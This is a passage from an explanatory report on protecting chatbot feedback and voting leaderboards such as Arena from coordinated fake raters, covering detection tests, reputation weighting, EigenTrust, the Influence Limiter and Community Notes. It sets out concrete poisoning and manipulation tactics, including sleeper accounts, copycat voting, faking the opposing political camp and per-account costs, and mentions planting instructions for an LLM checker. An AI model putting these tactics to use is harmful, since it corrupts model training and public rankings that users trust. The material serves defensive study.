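*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a different test, based on which models a user votes for. The site uses past votes to estimate how often an honest user would vote for each model, then calculates how likely the user's whole series of votes would be if the user were honest. It also simulates many honest users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them produce a series as unlikely as the real one. Even if every honest user behaved like the simulated ones, the test would wrongly flag about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in Arena's records.

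Huang and colleagues found that the test detects a careless attacker, who always votes for the target model and votes at random when it doesn't appear, because the random votes go to weak models far too often. But an attacker who uses the public ranking to vote for the higher-ranked model in those other battles easily avoids detection.

Min and colleagues tested the same defence against their own attack, which also uses votes between other models. The defence detected the version that uses the full record of past votes. But when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect on the ranking. The version that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

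Researchers also tested two simpler rules. One suspends a user who gives the same vote many times in a row. Even when it allowed 100 repeats, it removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target model was absent, but an attacker can get around it by voting randomly. The other rule discards surprising results regardless of who voted, so spreading votes over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. When the site discarded every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the attack still raised the target by 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter.

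More seriously, that filter would discard every honest vote for the weaker model. If one model beats another 75% of the time, that is a quarter of all honest votes. The stronger model would then appear to win every new battle, and real improvement in the weaker model would be hard to detect.

### Altered scores as a trap

Huang and colleagues propose detecting copycats, who vote according to the public leaderboard, by publishing slightly wrong scores. The site adds random noise to each model's published score and keeps the real scores private. Honest visitors don't vote by the leaderboard, so their votes still follow the real scores, while a copycat's votes follow the altered ones. The site can then compare how probable each user's votes are under the two sets of scores.

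This works faster when the alteration is larger. Suppose visitors really prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and the altered scores imply 40%. The site would need about 57 votes on that pair, on average, before the copycat's votes were 100 times as probable under the altered scores as under the real ones. But this alteration changes the gap between the two models by about 141 points, which would make the ranking meaningless. If the real figure is 52% and the altered one 48%, the gap changes by only about 28 points, but the site would need about 1,440 votes. An attacker who casts 50 votes per account would stop using each account long before then.

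In Huang and colleagues' simulations, more noise improved detection but also moved models further from their true ranks. These ranking errors harm everyone who relies on the leaderboard, including companies that would rank below a competitor only because of the noise.

One proposal is to give each user a different altered version. An attacker with 400 accounts could average the 400 versions and shrink the noise to a twentieth of its original size. Publishing one version for everyone prevents this, but then all users see the same errors.

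The trap also conflicts with letting outsiders check the ranking. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. A copycat could then calculate the real scores and would use those instead.

### Comparing raters with each other

If several people rate the same answer, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the correct rating. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. It first treats the majority rating of each answer as correct and counts how often each rater agrees with it. It then re-estimates the correct ratings, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and recalculates everyone's accuracy. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

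Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first approves of an answer and the others don't. If good and bad answers are equally common, the odds that this one is good are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the reliable rater outweighs the other two. Ratings from a troll who gives the wrong label 80% of the time are also useful, because the model learns to treat them as evidence for the opposite label.

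The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which isn't true of attackers who work together. If three of the five people who rate a set of answers agree to lie about all of them, the model starts with their false majority, estimates that the three liars are perfectly accurate, and takes the two honest raters' ratings to mean the opposite. A developer can prevent this by including some answers that its staff have already judged. But attackers with a narrow aim can rate those answers honestly and lie only about the topic they are targeting, such as mattresses.

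Agreement models also need several ratings per answer, so they suit teams of paid annotators better than chatbot users, who leave most answers unrated. A developer could show the same stored answers to several users, but those users would be judging answers to questions they never asked.

Detecting coordinated accounts requires less overlap. The developer can look for accounts that ask similar questions about the same unusual topic around the same time and rate in the same direction. Starting with a topic whose ratings have suddenly changed, and comparing only the accounts that rated it, makes more sense than searching all pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even a one-in-a-billion coincidence would turn up in about 500 innocent pairs.

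Suppose mattress questions normally get two ratings a day and one day get 40. Chance alone almost never produces such a jump, but the cause could be either an attack or a product recall that sent worried owners to their chatbots. The #keep4o posts also came in bursts, for reasons unrelated to fake accounts. Someone has to read the conversations to tell an attack from a recall.

### Checking whether a rating fits the answer

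A language model can check ratings more cheaply than a person can. The developer gives it the prompt, the answer and the rating, and asks whether the rating makes sense. This should catch a thumbs-up on gibberish, or a complaint about rudeness when the answer was polite. The check is much less useful if the rating concerns a fact that the model doesn't know.

The best evidence about this limit comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 complaints that users had made during real conversations and had a model revise each criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The complaints helped a small model more, raising its rate from 26% to 53%.

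A third model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged which revision was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time if the large model had written both revisions and 54% of the time if the small one had. The remaining cases include ties as well as choices of the uncorrected answer.

These percentages are uncertain because a model also labeled whether each problem had been fixed, and human annotators agreed only weakly with its labels on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in a parallel experiment where the researchers planted the errors themselves. In that experiment, the judge chose the corrected answer 81% of the time for the small model but only 55% for the large one, so it did poorly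 for the large model even when the right answer was clear.

The judging was also less accurate on errors that a model couldn't fix by itself. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 88% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, and 72% of the time on errors it needed the complaint to fix. If this holds more widely, a content check would tend to reject honest feedback in the cases where the model could learn from it.

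Models seem better at deciding whom a complaint applies to. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, which is a fair complaint but doesn't justify making every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It decided that 48% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 decisions. This kind of filter removes complaints that reflect personal taste, but it would let through a well-written lie about a mattress, because the lie would concern everyone who might buy that mattress.

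An attacker also writes part of what the checking model reads, and could presumably add a convincing fake source or even instructions to the checker. Developers would therefore do better to use a content check to flag ratings for human review than to let it delete them automatically.

### Tracing a changed answer back to its ratings

Sometimes the first sign of an attack is the chatbot's behaviour. If it starts recommending one brand of mattress to everybody, the developer can look for the ratings that caused this.

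The most reliable method is to remove some ratings, retrain and see whether the recommendation disappears, but nobody can test every combination this way. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that testing every combination would be impossible even on a leaderboard, where the calculation is simple. The 57,477 Arena votes in that study form about 1.65 billion pairs, so the researchers had to estimate each vote's influence instead.

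Similar estimates exist for language models and are called influence functions. Roughly, a rating gets a high score if it pushed the model during training in the direction that makes the suspicious answer more likely. These estimates are less precise than those for a leaderboard because a chatbot has billions of adjustable numbers and each training step depends on the earlier ones.

Even a perfect estimate of each vote's influence wouldn't show which votes were false. If a topic has 20 honest votes, 14 for answer A and 6 for answer B, nine false votes for B would put it ahead by 15 to 14. Removing any two of the 15 votes for B would restore A's lead, so the six honest votes have the same influence as the nine false ones. The developer would have to treat all 15 as suspect and use other evidence, such as the accounts' ages and the times of the votes, to tell them apart.

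Grouping the suspicious accounts first and then training without each group may be more practical. If one group out of 1,000 is responsible, the developer can find it in about ten rounds by leaving out half of the remaining groups each time. Retraining a reward model ten times takes much less compute than retraining a chatbot, but the developer would have to retrain the chatbot to trace an attack that shows up only in the finished chatbot. The developer must also have kept a record of which account submitted each rating, perhaps for months, and users may reasonably object to that.

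### Most of the people flagged are honest

Suppose a chatbot has a million raters, 1,000 of them hostile, and a test catches 90% of the hostile raters and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 900 hostile raters and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the people it flags are hostile. The share is this low, even though the test is quite accurate, because honest raters outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1.

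Arena's test would do worse in the same population. At the strict setting's rates, it would flag 520 hostile raters and about 40,000 honest ones, so about 1.3% of those flagged would be guilty. At the loose setting, the figure would be about 0.3%. (With only 25 normal users in the trial, the real rate of false alarms could be well above or below the 4% that it found.)

A developer that banned everyone flagged by the better test would remove about 11 honest customers for each attacker. If it instead gave the flagged accounts a tenth of the normal weight, the hostile raters' total influence would fall by 81% and the honest raters' by only 0.9%. Users would keep their accounts, and mistakes would be easy to reverse. A flag justifies giving someone's ratings less weight or having a person review them, but not a ban.

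Ignoring flagged ratings completely, instead of giving them a tenth of the normal weight, would remove slightly more of the hostile influence (90%) and still only 1% of the honest influence. But the honest people whom a test flags are those who disagree with the crowd, and many may share a language, a religion or a disability. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of raters overall but 20% of the speakers of a small language, ignoring them would remove a fifth of the feedback in that language. Reducing the weight of their ratings to a tenth would preserve some of their influence.

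A second test helps if it relies on different evidence. If another test with the same error rates were applied only to the flagged accounts, it would flag 810 hostile raters and about 100 honest ones, so 89% of those flagged twice would be hostile. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An honest rater with unusual opinions would probably be flagged both by a test of voting patterns and by a language model that judges whether ratings are sensible, but not by a check of payment cards.

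The developer can also start with topics where attackers are more common. Among the 29 people who rated the mattress answers, 9 were hostile. The original test would be expected to flag about 8 of them and 0.2 honest raters, so nearly everyone flagged would be hostile. The test is therefore very good on a topic that already looks suspicious, even though it is almost useless on all raters at once. People who review accounts by hand should probably start with such topics too. At two minutes per account, checking all 10,890 flagged accounts would take about 360 hours, while checking the mattress raters would take about one.

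### What companies have disclosed

Meta's published filters for BlenderBot 3 and its later chatbots address data quality more than organised attacks. Neither OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update nor Cursor's description of Composer's training mentions screening for dishonest raters. Google researchers took part in the study that proposed altered leaderboards, but that study covers votes on Arena, not feedback on Google's own chatbot.

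Arena has been more open about its methods, though it isn't clear which of them it uses. In an older policy, now marked as out of date, Arena named Sybil attacks as a particular concern and listed statistical methods and optional logins as planned defences. Zhao, Rush and Goyal had already described the statistical test as part of Arena's quality control in 2024. Either the policy was already outdated or the test was not yet running on all live votes.

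Even a developer that keeps its test secret could publish how many honest raters the test wrongly flags, and in which languages. Honest users would then know how likely the developer is to discount their feedback.

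## Giving raters a reputation

Giving flagged accounts a tenth of the normal weight is a simple form of reputation weighting, which counts a rater's judgements more or less according to that rater's record. On the mattress topic, 14 honest people chose answer A and 6 chose B, so nine false votes for B were enough to reverse the result. If the false votes came from new accounts with a tenth of the normal weight, they would add only 0.9, and A would still lead by 14 to 6.9. But this assumes that all 20 honest raters have full weight, which they can earn only if the developer can recognise a good record.

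### What to measure a record against

The easiest way to check a rater is to compare them with other raters. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) take pairs of answers that several annotators have judged and use the Dawid–Skene model, with ties allowed, to estimate each annotator's reliability and a label for each pair. The developer then trains the chatbot with DPO on these labels and gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agree. By their formula, a pair that divides the reliable annotators evenly still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one. They report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

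Any method that rewards agreement risks punishing people for having unusual tastes. Suppose 70% of raters like short answers, 30% like long ones, and half of the comparisons depend on length. If everyone is honest and agrees on the other half, raters in the majority will match the most common choice every time, and those in the minority will match it half the time. Weighting raters by how often they match would cut the minority's share of the influence from 30% to about 18%. This could easily happen in practice. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that raters' culture and experience can lead to drastically different judgements. An attacker, meanwhile, can build a good record by guessing what most people will say.

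A developer could instead compare raters' judgments with those of experts. This protects a minority of raters who are right, but only if the experts agree with them, and experts who can judge long answers are hard to hire. Cai and Li (2025) say in *Users as Annotators* that the method also doesn't suit live users, because a chatbot company can't choose what users ask or make them judge an answer twice.

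Checkable outcomes, such as whether a program runs, are harder to dispute. But matters of taste have no such outcomes, and someone who rates code accurately may still lie about products such as mattresses.

Another option is to compare raters with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to annotators whose judgements change over time, with the wording of the question or with the order of the answers. This is fairer to minorities, because someone with unusual but consistent tastes keeps full weight. However, a script that always prefers the sponsor's brand would also keep full weight, and an honest but inconsistent person could lose some. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while labelling systematically distort the labels.

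Cai and Li's own method works with live users. The chatbot sometimes shows a user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one, and the developer records how often the user picks the stronger model's answer:

chance of picking the stronger model = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5, and someone who clicks at random has an η of 0. The developer trains only on the attentive users' choices, and Cai and Li report that this improved the resulting model. The estimate needs plenty of data, because in ten comparisons a random clicker has about a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times.

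The method can also misclassify an honest person as careless. Cai and Li point out that an attentive user with a μ of 60% produces the same votes as someone with a μ of 100% who is hardly paying attention. For most of their analysis, they assume that μ is known and equal for everyone. Under that assumption, a speaker of a language in which the stronger model is no better would look like a random clicker. They suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account. Even so, η measures carelessness, not honesty, so an attacker who lies only about mattresses would keep a high score.

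These are research methods, and there is little public evidence that chatbot developers use anything like them. Meta's user filter for BlenderBot 3 was a crude version that gave each user a weight of either 0 or 1. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* lists defences for Arena that block or slow down suspicious voters instead of giving voters different weights. Outside chatbots, X's Community Notes does score the people who rate its notes.

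### EigenTrust

Older work on reputation dealt with the same problem of anonymous strangers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) covers file-sharing networks, where people download files from each other's computers and some of the files are fakes. Each computer counts its good downloads from every other computer, subtracts the bad ones, treats negative totals as zero and scales the resulting ratings to add up to one. EigenTrust then gives each computer a trust score by adding up the others' ratings of it, weighted by their own trust scores. Since every score depends on the others, the calculation starts from a guess and repeats until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

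A gang could cheat by having its members praise only each other, which would trap trust inside the group. To prevent this, every round returns a fixed share of the trust to a few computers known to be honest, such as those of the network's designers. In the simulations, gangs gained a great deal of trust without this safeguard. With it, when a gang made up 40% of the network, about 10% of downloads were fakes, compared with about 87% when EigenTrust wasn't used at all.

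The gang did better when its members earned trust by supplying some real files. When they did so half of the time, fakes rose to 28% of downloads. The gang was more efficient when some members supplied only real files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others who supplied only fakes. Spreading 5,000 fakes this way required about 400 real files, compared with more than 1,000 when each member supplied both. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues later confirmed that EigenTrust does poorly against two kinds of attacker working together. Its weakness is assuming that someone who supplies good files will also rate others honestly.

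EigenTrust also has to let newcomers earn trust, so in the simulations it sent 10% of download requests to computers with none. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could fill this group with throwaway identities, which would spread fake files and crowd out honest newcomers. They suggest making new identities harder to create.

A chatbot's users don't rate each other, so a developer would have to replace these opinions with agreement about answers. But the developer's own staff could fill the role of the trusted computers, and their judgements could anchor everyone else's scores.

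### The Influence Limiter

EigenTrust's evidence comes from simulations. The Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007 for recommender systems, comes with a mathematical guarantee. In their summary, Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explain that the system tracks how much each rating changes the prediction for a target user, such as Alice. When Alice later rates the same film, the system checks whether the change brought the prediction closer to her rating. If it did, the rater gains credit, and if it made the prediction worse, the rater loses credit. The system then limits the rater's influence on the next film so that the most harm the rater could do is

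credit earned so far + c/n

where c is the total damage the site will tolerate and n is the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand. Each account's harm can therefore exceed its help by at most c/n, and n accounts together can do at most c of net damage. If c is one star of prediction error and n is 1,000, a new account can add at most a thousandth of a star.

The guarantee doesn't cover an unlimited number of accounts. Someone with 10,000 accounts could do up to ten stars of damage in this example. It holds under mild technical assumptions about the attack, but requires no assumption about how many raters are honest. It also has two important limits:

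- It covers net damage over all films, so a rater who has been helpful can do a lot of harm to one film.
- It counts only the immediate change in a prediction. A false rating that distorts later predictions, after more ratings arrive, can do further damage that the bound leaves out.

Unlike scoring people by agreement, the Influence Limiter gives no credit to a copycat who repeats what others have already said, because the copycat's rating doesn't change the prediction. Resnick and Sami also show that someone who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

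This method would be difficult to use on a chatbot, because hardly any answer gets a second rating to check the first against. Resnick and Sami allow the target to be a group of users who all get the same recommendations, and a chatbot's users are roughly such a group. But if the public supplied the checks, attackers could confirm each other's false ratings. The developer would probably have to use trusted annotators instead, at least for a sample of answers.

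### What honest newcomers lose

The system can't distinguish an honest newcomer from an attacker, so it ignores most of the information in both of their ratings. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the amount of information the Influence Limiter discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), where n is the number of fake accounts and c is the limit on the immediate damage they can do together. In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), they proved that any system that enforces such a limit must, in the worst case, discard an amount that also grows with log(n/c), so no other method can do fundamentally better.

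The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some will happen to look well informed, and it takes many ratings to distinguish them from people who are. A system that limits the influence of lucky guessers must therefore also limit the influence of informed newcomers. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the system has to ignore everyone.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose that each good rating doubles the harm an account could do. An account that starts with a thousandth of a star needs about ten good ratings to reach a full star, and one that starts with a millionth needs about 20. Protecting against a thousand times as many fake accounts therefore costs each honest person only ten more ratings. (Real accounts would probably earn credit more slowly and less evenly.)

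Needing ten or 20 ratings to build a reputation is a modest requirement on MovieLens, where the average user had rated far more films than that, but not on Arena, where the average voter casts 3.5 votes. After three good ratings, an account that started with a thousandth of a star of influence could still move a prediction by less than a hundredth of a star. On Arena, the system would therefore learn almost entirely from its most active users.

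### Free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) explains why trusting new accounts until they misbehave fails when people can change their names freely. Anyone with a bad reputation can discard it and return as a newcomer, so a developer has to trust new accounts less than those with a good record.

They studied a game in which strangers meet in pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If names are free, the best stable arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players sometimes cheat them. The average payoff then falls from 1 to

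1 − α/(2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave and are replaced in each round. With 10% turnover, the loss is about 5%, and with 20% it is about 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. A few malicious players have the same effect as mistakes. Some gentler arrangements work in a population of perfect players, but a single slip can make everyone stop cooperating.

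An entry fee removes the need for dues, but it excludes people who can't afford it and may be too low to deter the rich. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, an early version of the personhood credential.

Punishing chatbot raters for a bad record achieves little if a new account costs 26 cents. Ratings from new accounts therefore have to start with a low weight, which leaves everyone who uses the model worse off because it learns less from new users.

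### A sleeper account

An attacker can get round a low starting weight with a sleeper account, which rates honestly for months and then lies once. Suppose new accounts have a weight of 0.1 and accounts with 50 good ratings have a weight of 1. Of the 20 honest people who rated the mattress answers, ten have established accounts and ten have new ones. In each group, seven chose A and three chose B. The weighted totals are 7.7 for A and 3.3 for B, so the attacker has to add more than 4.4 to B's total for B to win.

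The table compares the attacker's options. Each account costs 26 cents. A rating costs one cent from an AI agent, as in the earlier estimate, and about 33 cents from a person who is paid $10 an hour and takes two minutes per rating.

| Attack | Accounts | Ratings | Cost with an AI agent | Cost with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation weighting | 9 | 9 | $2.43 | $5.34 |
| Weighting, new accounts | 45 | 45 | $12.15 | $26.70 |
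| Weighting, sleeper accounts | 5 | 255 | $3.85 | $86.30 |

Reputation weighting makes the attack five times as expensive for someone who uses new accounts. But it reduces the number of accounts needed from nine to five for an attacker who uses sleepers, which are accounts that build a good record before the attack. This is because it also reduces the weight of the ten honest newcomers who would have opposed the lie. Building a record is worth the money only if an AI agent does the work instead of a person. With an agent, sleepers remain cheaper than new accounts until the developer requires more than about 215 good ratings, which very few honest users would ever reach.

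The sleepers might keep their good records. If the developer judges raters by whether they agreed with the later consensus, the sleepers will appear to have been right and the people who chose A wrong, because the five lies changed that consensus. The attacker could then use the same accounts on another topic for a few cents. Comparing ratings with expert labels would expose the lies, but only if an expert happened to check the mattress answers.

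Neither of the older systems solves this problem. The Influence Limiter would make the sleepers contribute something useful first, which is harder than agreeing with the crowd, but they could then use the credit to mislead people about mattresses. Predictions would be no worse overall, but mattress buyers could still be harmed, and an attacker who sells mattresses would willingly give good advice about cake recipes to gain that influence. Kamvar and colleagues consider a similar attacker, who sends a virus in one file out of every hundred, and write that EigenTrust does not address this threat.

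A developer could keep a separate record for each topic, so that credit a rater earned on recipes wouldn't count towards ratings on mattresses. That would work for topics that people rate often. On a topic with only 20 honest ratings, hardly any honest rater would have a record, so records wouldn't help distinguish them from attackers.

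## Ranking by agreement across opposing groups

A rater's history shows how reliable they are and whom they usually agree with. Bridging-based ranking uses these patterns of agreement to favour items that people on opposing sides both approve of. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say bridging aims to increase understanding and trust between divided groups. They contrast it with ranking by engagement, which puts a post at the top of your feed if people similar to you enjoyed it, even if everyone else hated it. A simple bridging rule would instead put a post at the top if both political parties liked it.

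Ovadya and Thorburn wanted bridging to make public debate less destructive, but it also weakens a common kind of brigading. A campaign usually recruits from one side, through a hashtag or a group chat, so more votes only add approval from that side. To raise the ranking further, the campaign needs votes from people who normally disagree with it, and they are much harder to recruit.

### How Community Notes scores a note

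The largest test of the idea is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch on what was then Twitter. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), volunteers need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring.

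Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

A position is a positive or negative number. The product of a rater's position and a note's position raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. Nobody enters anyone's politics into the system. The system fits all the numbers together so that its predictions come close to the real ratings, and people who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar positions. In the United States the two sides are recognisably left and right. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican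 members of Congress were on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats were on the other.

In the original version, scoring takes four steps:

1. Drop notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Fit the formula. Provisionally label a note helpful if its quality is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or less. Anything in between needs more ratings.
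3. Drop raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings match these labels, along with people who have written too many bad notes.
4. Fit the formula again without them, and apply the same thresholds.

The third step removed about half of the raters. It counts only early ratings because X publishes ratings after a 48-hour delay, and later raters could copy the result.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 0.40 threshold was still the basic rule in the code X published in June 2025. A note's position must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X keeps rescoring notes after it displays them, so a note can lose its helpful status and regain it (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). In November 2025, after complaints that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way of combining ratings, according to *Community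 Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

If only left-wing raters have seen a note and all of them like it, the formula alone can attribute their approval to either quality or politics. The fitting therefore includes a penalty for large numbers, and the penalty on quality (0.15) is five times the penalty on position (0.03). If these raters all have a position of 1 and average leniency, and the overall mean is 0.17 (the value Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full data), each approval leaves 0.83 to explain. The split with the smallest total penalty assigns five times as much to the product of the rater's and note's positions as to quality. Quality therefore gets only about 0.14, which is too low for the note to be shown.

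### Two notes with 80% approval

The same thing happens when both camps rate a note but one camp supplies most of the ratings. In this invented example, 50 people rate each note, and left-wing raters have a position of 1 and right-wing raters −1. It leaves out the penalties and differences in leniency to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 40 of 40 | 20 of 25 |
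| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 10 | 20 of 25 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Quality | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Position | 0.50 | 0 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

With these simplifications, a note's quality is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus the overall mean. The camps count equally, no matter how many people from each one rate the note. If another 1,000 left-wing users approve of note A, its overall approval rises to 99% but its quality stays at 0.33.

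Hiding a note is much easier than promoting one. If 34 more right-wing users mark note B unhelpful, approval on the right falls to 34%, the note's quality drops just below 0.40, and X stops showing it. Bridging makes it hard for one camp to promote a note alone, but it effectively lets either camp block a note.

### Evidence from X

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of its users. In April 2022, people who saw a misleading post with a note that the formula had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw only the post. About 64% of users found these notes helpful. In an earlier survey, notes the formula scored highly reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had approved. But Twitter used that survey to choose among several algorithms, so luck may have helped the winner, as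 it can when a company tests many chatbots on Arena. The April figure is more trustworthy, though it is based on only 46 notes. In a separate experiment on live traffic, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

Few notes reach readers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the 1.9 million notes proposed by March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, X had displayed 12% and rejected 3%, while the other 85% had no verdict. A more recent count on Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the visible share at 10.9%. In early 2025, half of the notes that reached helpful status did so more than 15 hours after the original post, by which time many people had presumably seen the post without the note.

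Notes about divisive subjects are the least likely to be shown. During the 2024 American presidential election, X showed 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found similar but smaller gaps in Britain, France and Germany. X showed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. This pattern can arise without cheating, because a rule that requires agreement will hide notes on subjects where people disagree.

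Some of the hidden notes are bad, so the display rate doesn't measure how many good ones the system hides. Truong and colleagues estimated this by running X's code on simulated ratings, where they knew each note's true quality. When 2,000 honest raters each rated every note, the system hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on X, again with only honest raters, it hid at least 30% to 40%. The two tests also differed in other ways, but sparse ratings probably explain much of the gap.

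### Hiding notes with bad raters

Truong and colleagues then added raters who marked helpful notes unhelpful and rated everything else honestly. The simulation had 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When the bad raters targeted only notes that leaned one way, the damage began once they made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, X's code hid every helpful note in the targeted group without affecting the others. If honest raters were polarised or rated mostly one side's notes, as few as 5% bad raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

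Bad raters who attacked all helpful notes didn't need to coordinate. Once they made up about 12% of raters, no helpful note got through. The filter for unreliable raters caught most of them below that level, but above it they shifted the provisional labels so far that their own ratings looked accurate. A majority of liars causes the same problem for Dawid–Skene.

With enough bad raters, the attack on all helpful notes removed them from display, leaving only unhelpful ones. The targeted attack did the same within the targeted group but hardly affected other notes. Both attacks hardly changed how many unhelpful notes were displayed. Truong and colleagues did not simulate raters who tried to promote a bad note.

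These percentages refer to raters across the whole site. By March 2025 about 821,000 people had rated at least ten notes, so an attacker would need roughly 43,000 extra accounts to make up 5% of raters and 205,000 to make up 20%. Phone codes for 43,000 accounts would cost $4,300 at ten cents each. If each account rated about 170 notes, as the simulated raters did, using an AI agent at one cent per rating would add more than $70,000. Hiding a single note would be far cheaper, because an attacker could do it with a few dozen accounts.

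In March 2025, a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as unhelpful, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note reached helpful status at some point, but that doesn't show how many subscribers voted or how close they came to hiding it.

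### Joining the other camp

An attacker who wants to promote a note can fake the approval it needs from the other side. The attacker opens accounts and has them rate notes the way members of the opposing camp do, which is easy because X publishes everyone's ratings. Once the formula has placed the accounts in that camp, they approve the target note. In the example, 1,000 extra left-wing users couldn't get note A displayed, but two fake right-wing accounts could, by raising approval on the right to 2 in 12 and the note's quality to 0.41.

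A real note would probably take more than two, because the penalties also hold its score down and a note that attracts attention soon collects more ratings. Preparing the accounts isn't difficult, though. They have to be six months old, rate at least ten notes and agree with the provisional labels two-thirds of the time. They can meet the rating requirements by rating honestly on scams and faked photographs, where the two camps agree anyway. Like other sleeper accounts, they build up a good reputation, but they also build up a political identity.

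An attacker may not need a false identity. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalty keeps a rater's position close to zero until there are enough ratings to move it. The system therefore treats newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters have the most influence on quality. If everyone who approves of a note has a position of zero, the product is also zero, so nearly all of the 0.83 has to go into quality, instead of the 0.14 that committed partisans would add. The minimum of ten ratings keeps out new accounts, but an account with ten well-chosen ratings could still look neutral.

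Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a sensitivity, which multiplies the note's quality in the formula. It starts at 1 and rises if the person's ratings, after subtracting leniency and politics, closely follow the estimated quality of notes. If they don't, it falls towards zero. On 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 American election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current system's accuracy. When the researchers simulated coordinated attacks on notes from the opposing side, the targets' scores moved substantially less than under the current system.

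They also show why simpler weighting would backfire. If a developer gave more weight to the raters whose behaviour the formula predicts best, extreme partisans would gain influence because they are very predictable.

Goyal and colleagues claim only to protect against naive attacks. A new account still starts with ordinary influence, and a sleeper account that has rated well for months could gain more influence than the average honest person. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the number of displayed notes that lean one way. This could reveal a large campaign, but not a few accounts that promote one note.

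### Training models to win over both sides

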